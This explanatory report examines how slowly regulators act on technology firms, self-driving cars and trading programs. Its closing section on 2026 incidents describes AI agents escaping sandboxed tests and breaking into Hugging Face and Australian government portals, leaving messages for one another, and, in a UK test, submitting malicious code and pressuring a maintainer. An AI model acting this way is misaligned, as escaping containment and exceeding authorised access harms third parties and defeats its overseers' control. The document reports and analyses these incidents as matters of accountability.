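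Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed €652 million in fines in 2024, including €310 million on LinkedIn and €251 million on Meta, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission issued fines of €652m in 2024*. In 2025 it imposed four fines totalling nearly €531 million. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* puts that year's total for all European privacy regulators at €1.1 billion, so Ireland accounted for almost half. The commission's fines since 2018 total €4.04 billion.

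However, this is the amount the Data Protection Commission has imposed, and a company does not have to pay until an Irish court confirms the fine. The commission also reports that companies brought more lawsuits over its cross-border inquiries in 2025.

The commission can move much faster to stop a practice than to punish a past breach, because no one has to agree on the size of a fine. In 2024, Euronews reported that the commission got Meta to halt an AI tool over concerns about training language models on Facebook and Instagram users' data.

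### Facebook and the second offence

In November 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it public or sharing it. Facebook settled by accepting a consent order, which places binding duties on a firm, usually without an admission of wrongdoing. The order became final in 2012. It prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required a reasonable privacy programme (Help Net Security, *FTC wants Facebook to boost accountability and transparency, imposes $5 billion penalty*).

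Facebook paid no fine in 2011 because, under American law, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first act of deception. It can fine a company only for breaking a specific rule or an existing order, so any penalty would have to wait for a second breach.

That breach came to light in March 2018, when newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. After investigating for about a year, the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty (FTC, 2019). Five of the six counts rested on the 2012 order, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Business Takeaways from the FTC $5 Billion Settlement with Facebook* (2019). The penalty came nearly eight years after the first settlement, and without that settlement there would probably have been no such penalty.

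The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner who voted against the settlement, objected that it did little to address Facebook's gains from its data practices. The company posted strong quarterly earnings the day the settlement was announced. Consumer Reports (2019), a consumer group, said the settlement was too weak to make a real difference and called on Congress to give the FTC more authority and resources.

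Because Facebook settled with the FTC twice, no court had to decide exactly what the 2012 order required. Settling can therefore slow later cases, since the next company in a similar dispute can argue the point from the beginning. A trial would certainly have taken longer, however, and the FTC might have won less.

### Google search, six years on

The US case against Google, by contrast, has gone through a full trial to a judgment. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in October 2020 under the Sherman Act, an 1890 law that forbids companies from maintaining a monopoly by excluding rivals. A second group of states sued that December.

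Their complaint concerned Google's payments to Apple, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default on their devices. By 2021 these payments had reached $26.3 billion a year, and about half of US searches went through the defaults. More searches gave Google more data, which made its results better and its advertising more profitable, and the profits paid for the next round of contracts. Mehta found that this kept the market from changing.

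| Date | Step | Full months since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2020 | The Justice Department and a group of states sue | 0 |
| 12 September 2023 | Trial begins | 34 |
| 5 August 2024 | Mehta rules that Google broke the law | 45 |
| 2 September 2025 | Mehta decides the remedies | 58 |
| 5 December 2025 | Final judgment | 61 |
| 16 January 2026 | Google appeals | 62 |
| 9 December 2026 | Earliest date both sides requested for argument | 73 |

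More than half of the time it took to reach a final judgment had passed when the trial began. Deciding on remedies for the breach then took another year, with further evidence and a three-week hearing. The judgment forbids exclusive contracts and limits default deals to one year. Google must also share search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results under five-year licences. Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban payments for default placement altogether. The remedies last six years, according to the ABA Journal; Google had asked for three and the government for ten.

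Both sides appealed. Google says people use its search engine "because they want to, not because they're forced to" (Mulholland, *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, 2026). The Justice Department and the states want the payment ban. The appeals court typically decides about a year after a notice of appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026), but by late October nine months had passed without a date for argument. The two sides have jointly asked the court to give the case priority (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The loser can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

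The market changed while the case was in court. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two years after the complaint against Google, and by 2025 Mehta was writing remedies that covered AI chatbots as well as search engines. Public Knowledge's *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies* argues that AI is the first real challenge to Google in years and will keep developing while the courts deliberate.

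Google says businesses need clearer rules, while the Justice Department says the rule was clear and Google broke it. Judge Mehta relied heavily on a 2001 appeal ruling against Microsoft, which had also shut rivals out of the best ways of reaching users. That precedent supports the government's position and makes this mainly a case of enforcement lag. Google had been paying Apple for exclusivity since 2005 and already handled 80% of US searches in 2009, so much of the lag came before anyone sued.

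### Rules that arrive late or disappear

Writing a new rule can take as long as suing under an old one. In 2019 the FTC began revising its rule on subscriptions, eventually aiming to make them as easy to cancel as to start. It proposed a text in 2023 and adopted the final version in October 2024. In July 2025, nearly six years after the work began and days before the main provisions were due to take effect, a federal appeals court struck the rule down because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis.

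In June 2023, the FTC sued Amazon under an existing statute, alleging that it enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. Amazon settled in September 2025, agreeing to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund customers $1.5 billion.

A higher level of government can also override a rule, which Americans call preemption. In 2003 California banned unsolicited commercial email, starting on 1 January 2004. Direct marketers wanted a single national standard. In December 2003 Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which let companies send such email until the recipient objected. The act overrode most state laws on the subject, including California's stricter one, which never took effect.

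Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, doesn't always slow regulation. CAN-SPAM gave a rule to states that had none, and a company can comply more easily with one standard than with fifty. Preemption is harder to defend when Congress sets no standard. A proposed ten-year halt on state regulation of AI would have blocked state rules without setting a federal one, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025.

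Europe may weaken its privacy law while regulators are still enforcing it. The European Commission has proposed simplifying the EU's digital rules, including the GDPR. In February 2026, European privacy authorities supported the general aim but raised significant concerns that the proposal would narrow data protection, according to Hayes Solicitors. A company several years into a GDPR dispute therefore has some reason to hope the law will change before the dispute ends.

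### Growing too big to ban

Some companies plan from the start to change the law. Pollman and Barry (2017) named this practice "regulatory entrepreneurship," a term they apply to any business that depends in large part on getting the law changed.

Some technology firms enter a market where their legal position is doubtful and grow as fast as they can. If officials move against them, they ask their users to complain. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* describes firms trying to become "too big to ban" before regulators can respond. A ban that would have annoyed a few enthusiasts in the first month would, three years later, take a service away from many voters, some of whom may earn a living from it. Uber's drivers and passengers and Airbnb's hosts gave those companies this kind of political support.

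Enforcement lag therefore postpones a fine and gives such a company time to build a constituency that may get the law changed, so that the old rule is never enforced. Rule lag and enforcement lag can reinforce each other in this way, since officials who hesitate to apply an old law may later have to negotiate a new one.

The law a technology firm is challenging may deserve to change. Tesla went public in the United States with a plan to sell cars directly to customers, and Pollman and Barry note that this meant fighting state laws on how cars could be sold. Those laws protected independent dealers from competition by manufacturers but did not clearly benefit drivers. Having many users is some evidence that a service is useful, but much weaker evidence about the harm it does to people who don't use it, such as an Airbnb host's neighbours.

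The strategy works best for a visible, popular service whose fate depends on elected officials. Popularity did not save Napster, whose opponents were copyright owners with a strong claim in federal court, where judges are not elected. The strategy also does not fit the Google case well, since few people would protest to defend a contract about default settings.

### What a delay is worth

Even a company with no political ambitions can profit from delay. Suppose an unlawful practice earns a company $2 million a month, and the company has a 50% chance of ever being fined $50 million for it. The expected fine is $25 million.

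If the authorities take 48 months to end the practice, the company gains $96 million against an expected fine of $25 million. If they take 6 months, it gains only $12 million. Under the same law and the same expected fine, the practice is profitable only if enforcement takes more than 12.5 months, the point at which the gain equals the fine.

A larger fine can compensate for slow enforcement, but to deter the 48-month practice at the same odds, it would have to exceed $192 million. If the company instead faced the $50 million fine and had to give up the full $96 million gain, it would have a 50% chance of paying $146 million. The expected cost would be $73 million, which is less than the gain, so the practice would remain worthwhile.

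The example leaves out several factors. A practice that lasts longer is more likely to be discovered, and a judge may increase the fine for it. Companies also worry about their reputation and legal costs. On the other hand, a fine paid years later costs less in today's money. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so the maximum rises with turnover and can matter to a very large firm in a way that a fixed sum would not. It does not directly account for duration, because the ceiling is the same for a breach of six months as for one of six years.

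### The case for slow procedure

Legal procedure exists partly to find out whether an accusation is wrong. In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled for Meta, finding that the FTC had not proved that the company held a monopoly. The FTC has appealed. If the judge was right, a quick order to break up the company would have been a serious and possibly irreversible mistake. But he assessed the market as it stood by the time of the ruling, when TikTok had become a major competitor, so the five-year wait may have helped Meta win.

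The Google case also supports some patience, because a faster court might have ordered the sale of Chrome. The government asked for the sale, but Mehta concluded after hearing the evidence that Google's conduct did not justify it. The government has not appealed that part of the ruling.

However, much of the delay described above, such as that caused by companies deleting messages or agencies lacking staff, does not help courts reach more accurate verdicts. An innocent company would presumably rather clear its name in one year than in five. The argument for slow procedure applies to time spent testing evidence and hearing objections, and it is strongest when a mistake would be hard to undo.

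Google relied on this last point when it asked Mehta to suspend data-sharing during the appeal, arguing that it could not recover trade secrets from its rivals if it later won, according to The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). In May 2026 he refused for the time being, because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it might do, as MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reported. Google can ask again. It did not try to postpone the one-year limit on its contracts, which it could lengthen if it won. An appeal may therefore delay only the parts of a judgment that a court could not later reverse.

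## What happened when self-driving cars and trading programs broke the rules?

Before AI agents came into wide use, self-driving cars and trading programs were already acting without a person ordering each action. Nobody at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, tells a car when to change lanes, and no trader approves each order a program sends. When these systems broke the rules, the authorities usually found a person or company to hold responsible. They could act within days if the company needed a permit. They took about a year to punish a company that had failed to control its program or report a crash honestly, and four years or more to win a conviction or verdict over the harmful act itself.

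### The person at the wheel

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. By the time it predicted a collision, it could no longer avoid one, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard in that situation. Uber relied instead on Rafaela Vasquez, the employee in the driver's seat, who was looking down towards her phone.

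The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one to run more cars. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it handed the case to another county. In a one-page letter, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and received three years' probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), so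 no court decided how much the company was to blame.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the case, questions whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The safety board thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to respond. But it also called her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop watching it. Uber had not done enough to guard against this, so it shared the blame with Vasquez. It is troubling that the only person convicted had the least say over how the car worked.

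A civil jury can divide responsibility in a way a criminal court can't. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He reached for a phone he had dropped, and the car ran through a junction into a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee was to blame, since he had his foot on the accelerator and had admitted he wasn't watching the road. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

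In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. It held the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that anyone at Tesla intended the crash, but they needed the car's data. Tesla said it could not find the data, and a specialist working for the plaintiffs later recovered it from the car's computer. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla said it would appeal.

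### Cruise's false report

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, received its largest public penalties for how it described a crash. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, but it failed to detect that she was trapped underneath and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

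Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash within a day to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. Cruise's report left out the dragging, although NHTSA recorded that the company had given it a full video of the incident earlier that day. A second report, due within ten days, also left out the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had expected officials to understand what happened from the video without an explanation, and that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video when they played it to officials.

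California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, but the fines took longer. The state's utilities commission settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million but maintained that it had reviewed the crash reasonably and in good faith, as Products Liability Law Reporter noted.

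About six weeks later, Cruise admitted to the federal crime of providing a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, and prosecutors will drop the charge if the company meets its terms. Prosecutors took into account Cruise's internal investigation and its offer to cooperate, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. The three penalties came to about $2.1 million. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

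Prosecutors could show intent here because people had written the report. They did not have to establish why the car pulled over, or whether anyone could have foreseen it. A duty to report can therefore give prosecutors a human act to examine even when no human chose what the machine did. But it helps them only if they can find out what the report omitted, which they could do in this case because there was an injured woman and a video.

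### Tickets and permits

Until July 2026, police in California had no way to ticket a driverless car, because the state wrote its traffic tickets for human drivers. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped an empty Waymo for an illegal U-turn and had to let it go. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, acknowledged a "gap in how moving violations are handled", the Miami Herald reported. The rules lagged about four years behind San Francisco's first paid driverless rides in 2022.

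An officer can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer of a self-driving car. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the manufacturer 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the driving was dangerous. The manufacturer can dispute the violation, and a notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*.

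Land Line reported that critics complained the statute did not specify what would happen to a company that received a notice or failed to pass it on. The DMV has addressed the failure to pass on notices, and a company that withholds one may now lose its permit. But receiving a notice still has little effect on a manufacturer unless the DMV decides to act on it, whereas a human driver who gets a ticket usually has to pay a fine.

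The California DMV's power over self-driving car companies comes mainly from its permits. Its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that wants to offer driverless rides to test its cars for at least 50,000 miles, submit a detailed safety case and prove that it can pay for injuries. Each car must save its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. The DMV can demand further information about any incident. If it finds an "imminent hazard", it can immediately restrict where, when or how many cars operate.

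On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it could show that its cars respond safely to roadworks and emergency vehicles. Three of its cars had entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo pointed out that there had been no injuries or collisions, but it also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

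Six days is very fast, but it somewhat overstates how quickly the regulator dealt with the problem. Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones on 18 May, and the DMV had already imposed restrictions then, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Those restrictions evidently did not solve the problem.

The DMV did not have to prove that anyone at Waymo had been careless, and Waymo could not delay the order by challenging it. A manufacturer can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. Airbnb, by contrast, persuaded a judge to suspend New York's 2018 data law.

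### A duty to control the program

Trading law does more than road law to make companies responsible for controlling their machines. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders set off old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The code was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but an earlier change had disconnected the part that kept count. The code therefore turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, and Knight traded about 397 million shares.

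The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, just over fourteen months later. It applied its 2010 market access rule, which requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to keep controls "reasonably designed" to limit the risks. The controls must block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over them, with some exceptions, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

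The SEC only had to show that Knight's controls were inadequate, not that Knight intended the trades, and it had plenty of evidence. For example, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but staff did not generally read such messages. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The word "reasonably" makes the duty resemble the duty of care in negligence law, but a broker can break this rule just by having poor controls, even if no one has been harmed.

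Since 2018 the EU has required investment firms that use trading algorithms to test them and to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Firms must also record which algorithm made a trading decision. Since 2017 FINRA, which supervises brokers in the United States, has required the people mainly responsible for designing a member firm's trading algorithms to register with it.

### Intent in the design of a program

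Some trading offences do require intent. In 2010 Congress banned "spoofing", which it defined as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade happens. Suppose a trader wants to buy oil for slightly less than the market price. His program places a small buy order at that lower price, then several very large sell orders. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices, and one of them fills his small order. The program immediately cancels the large orders. It can then do the same in reverse to sell the oil at a higher price.

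Michael Coscia, a New Jersey commodities trader, made about $1.4 million in ten weeks in 2011 using a program that placed large orders and then cancelled them. It could complete a cycle in less than a second. He argued that the large orders were real because anyone quick enough could have accepted them, and that other traders also cancelled most of their orders.

Prosecutors inferred Coscia's intent largely from the program's design. It cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, or as soon as anyone began to fill one. The programmer who wrote it testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act as decoys. On the Chicago exchange, about 36% of his small orders went through but only 0.08% of his large ones. A jury convicted him in November 2015, four years after the trades, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017.

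Coscia did not choose the individual orders his trading program placed, but this did not protect him because he had specified their purpose. When an AI agent works out its own way to reach a goal, prosecutors have no comparable specification to use as evidence, so intent is much harder to prove.

### Five years to find a trader

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell by about 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and then quickly recovered most of the loss. That September American regulators published a joint report on this "flash crash". It focused on an investment fund that had used an automated program to sell $4.1 billion of futures, and it did not mention Navinder Sarao.

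Sarao traded from his parents' house in west London. His program placed large sell orders close to the market price and kept moving them so that nobody would accept them. The Chicago exchange had questioned him about his orders before the crash. According to later press accounts, another trader spotted the pattern in market data and reported it to the authorities. British police arrested Sarao in April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016. American prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash, though many economists doubt he could have caused it alone.

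The spoofing ban was not yet in force in May 2010, but fraud and market manipulation were already illegal. The exchange had records of his orders and knew which account they came from. The delay came from finding the pattern among millions of other orders and building a case from it.

### How long each case took

| Case | Responsible party | Rule | Time from the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | The safety driver | Criminal endangerment | 5 years 4 months to the guilty plea |
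| Tesla, Key Largo | The driver (67%) and Tesla (33%) | Product liability for Tesla's share | 6 years 3 months to the verdict |
| Cruise, the crash | The company | State permit | 22 days to the suspension |
| Cruise, the report | The company | Ban on false records | 13 months to the criminal settlement |
| Waymo on freeways | The company | State permit | 6 days to the bar |
| Knight Capital | The company | Market access rule | 14 months to the penalty |
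| Coscia | The trader who commissioned the program | Spoofing and fraud | 4 years to the conviction |
| Sarao | The trader who used the program | Spoofing and fraud | Nearly 5 years to the arrest |

The fast measures were also the mildest, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Waymo can return to the freeways once it satisfies the DMV. Coscia went to prison, and a legal system should demand more evidence before it imprisons someone. Still, only the permit measures stopped a machine from continuing to do something dangerous while the authorities investigated.

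### Which of these conditions hold for AI agents?

Most of the conditions that helped the authorities in these cases are weak or missing for general-purpose AI agents, such as the shop owner's agent that found a rival's password and copied the rival's price list.

The owner did not need a permit to use the agent. Self-driving car companies are few enough for a regulator to know them all. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies had permits to test cars with a driver aboard, and six had permits to test without one. No regulator could keep track of every shop with an agent. A government could license developers instead, since far fewer companies train leading models. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also cut off a customer. But that would not work for a model that people have already downloaded.

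It is also harder to define where an agent may go than where a car may. In California, a manufacturer must tell the DMV which roads and conditions its self-driving cars are designed for, and certify that they can't drive themselves anywhere else. A limit like "no freeways" is easy to understand and check. A ban on logging in to other companies' databases would prevent the intrusion, but it would also stop the agent from using a supplier's database with permission.

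Records exist in many cases, but the deployer or developer often decides what to keep and for how long. Thirty seconds of data may explain a car crash because everyone knows when the crash happened. But the rival might not notice the intrusion until months later, and investigators would need records of the whole task, including the owner's instructions and every step the agent took. Even a dedicated accident board could do little if the owner had deleted the logs.

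Reporting duties have a similar weakness, because copying a price list leaves the original intact, whereas a car crash usually causes visible damage or has a witness. A 2025 California law requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents, but it is aimed at deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the shop owner's agent would fall well outside it.

Cars can be traced by their number plates, and trading orders through the firms that send them to the exchange. An agent may log in from a rented server with somebody else's password, so the rival may not know whom to complain to. Even if investigators identify the shop owner, the law could punish the person nearest the machine, as it did in the Tempe case. The owner may have had no more influence over the agent's design than Vasquez had over Uber's braking system.

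Legal duties to control agents look the most promising, because a regulator can enforce them without explaining why an agent acted as it did. The law could require companies that develop or deploy agents to limit which accounts the agents can use, cap their spending and be able to stop them immediately. But the controls Knight lacked mostly involved arithmetic, such as checking whether an order exceeds a million dollars, which a computer can do easily. Whether a login is authorised is harder to check, because it may depend on a contract or on what someone said in an email. The safest control would be to let agents use only approved sites, but that would make them much less useful.

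A duty of control also doesn't guarantee that companies will have good controls. The market access rule had applied to Knight for about a year when its program ran out of control. Knight also had a strong reason to be careful, because it stood to lose its own money. The eventual fine was less than 3% of what it lost in those 45 minutes. The shop owner has much less reason to be careful, because when the agent copies the rival's prices, the rival bears the loss. A fine for poor controls would therefore have to be large and likely enough to make the owner care about the rival's loss.

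## What happened when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

In 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of several outside organisations during training and tests. OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and of the Australian government. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents. In a test by a British government institute, an agent attacked a real software project. None of the companies had directed its agents to break into these organisations. No criminal charge or settlement appears to have followed by early December.

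### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could find and exploit security flaws. It had removed some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its systems to get them. The research model did most of this. In its public disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident."

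The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, which it released in late August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices some of this at about the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
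| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI links them to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

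Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about an attack by agents on its own network. While investigating that attack, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and said that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

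OpenAI therefore took nine days from the first break-in to discover that its agents were responsible, and it might have taken longer if the agents had left OpenAI's network alone. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, write that OpenAI "waited" until five days after Hugging Face's disclosure to confirm its part. This is a little unfair, because the company had the evidence for only about one of those days.

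The earlier dates look worse for OpenAI. When the tests resumed on 7 July, it knew that agents had taken over one of its internal services. It had blocked the weaknesses it found, but the agents escaped again by another route within a day. The agents had also been leaving messages for one another since May, and the incident responders had not realised how much this mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

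Anyone suing OpenAI for negligence would probably start with those weeks. OpenAI could reply that trouble inside its own network did not make an attack on another company foreseeable. But agents in separate training runs had already used other people's Hugging Face logins in May, although it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew this at the time.

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, according to an independent report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, cited in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). OpenAI also found that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. They only read data in two of the accounts, and used the other two to store or relay material.

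### Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British test

Anthropic revealed in July that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. It then began to review whether models could reach the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for letting one of its models onto the internet, where it hacked another company. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Google had made a similar disclosure by late September.

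Much less is known about these cases than about the Hugging Face case. Smalley and Greig noted that at the end of September Anthropic had still not named the three organisations. Unless a victim comes forward, outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of what its model did. Hugging Face went public before OpenAI did and had its own records to compare with OpenAI's.

In the British case, unlike OpenAI's incidents, one organisation built the agent and another ran it. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. If the maintainer had sued, a court would have had to consider both the institute, as deployer, and Anthropic, as developer.

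### The Medicare portal

The Australian intrusion began in June, when OpenAI asked a model, during training and evaluation, to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to a company statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them. It then found a way into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and searched internal files and source code for the answer.

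The June case is closer than the Hugging Face case to the example of the shop owner whose agent logged in to a rival's database, because OpenAI had only asked for a number. In July it had set its agents to practise hacking, though not on Hugging Face.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay that followed the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a government minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. The breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States, so many accounts give that date.

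| From | To | Days | Who mainly caused the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach, 19 June | OpenAI's internal record, by 12 August | Up to 54 | OpenAI, which had not noticed what its agent did |
| Internal record | Email to a public inbox, 10 September | At least 29 | OpenAI, which wanted to finish investigating |
| Email | Services Australia confirms the flaw, 15 September | 5 | The government, though OpenAI chose the inbox |
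| Confirmation | Prime minister's disclosure, 24 September | 9 | The government |

The whole chain took 97 days. OpenAI mainly caused the first 83, or about 86% of the total, and the government the last 14.

For most of the first 54 days, nobody knew about the breach. OpenAI started reviewing its agents' past activity only after the Hugging Face intrusion, and without that incident it might never have found this one. Services Australia, which runs the portal, had not detected the breach itself and learned of it only from OpenAI's email, whereas Hugging Face detected its intruders within days.

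The next 29 days are the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI knew that its agent had broken into a foreign government's system but did not report it. OpenAI later said it had waited because it wanted to give a full account. Meanwhile, the flaw presumably stayed open for anyone else to find. The eventual account was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote in its 10 September email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials (passwords and similar login details), but its statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

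OpenAI took at least 29 days to report a breach it knew about, and it sent the report to an address meant for tips from the public. Cruise, by contrast, had one day to report its robotaxi crash to the US road safety regulator.

The email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and opened the message on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Staff started validating the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on Tuesday, 15 September. That same day they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

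OpenAI had offered in that email to brief the agency's security staff and supply evidence. Services Australia first asked the company for details twelve days later, on 22 September. Some of the government's delay was reasonable, since an agency should check an unexpected tip-off and fix a flaw before publicising it. The agency's delay in asking OpenAI what had happened is harder to explain. By the time it asked, government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

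Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese finally disclosed OpenAI's breach of an Australian health department website on 24 September, Australian time, while he was in New York for the UN General Assembly. He was extremely concerned about the breach and OpenAI's slowness to reveal it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

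### Three more Australian websites

OpenAI's review also found agent activity on the websites of a New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It is less clear that the agents broke into these sites. At the crime bureau, a model sent requests through a public mapping tool and received system settings and logs as well as statistics. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI could not say how much of that information was supposed to be public.

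Agents tried and failed to get past access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare, and what they did download seems to have been public already. Smalley and Greig reported that OpenAI decided the incident was not serious enough to require disclosure under its own criteria. A company that writes its own criteria can exclude failed break-ins. OpenAI has since notified Australia about a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

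OpenAI's agents tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website. They also copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without authorisation from the people training them.

### The US Congress and the FBI

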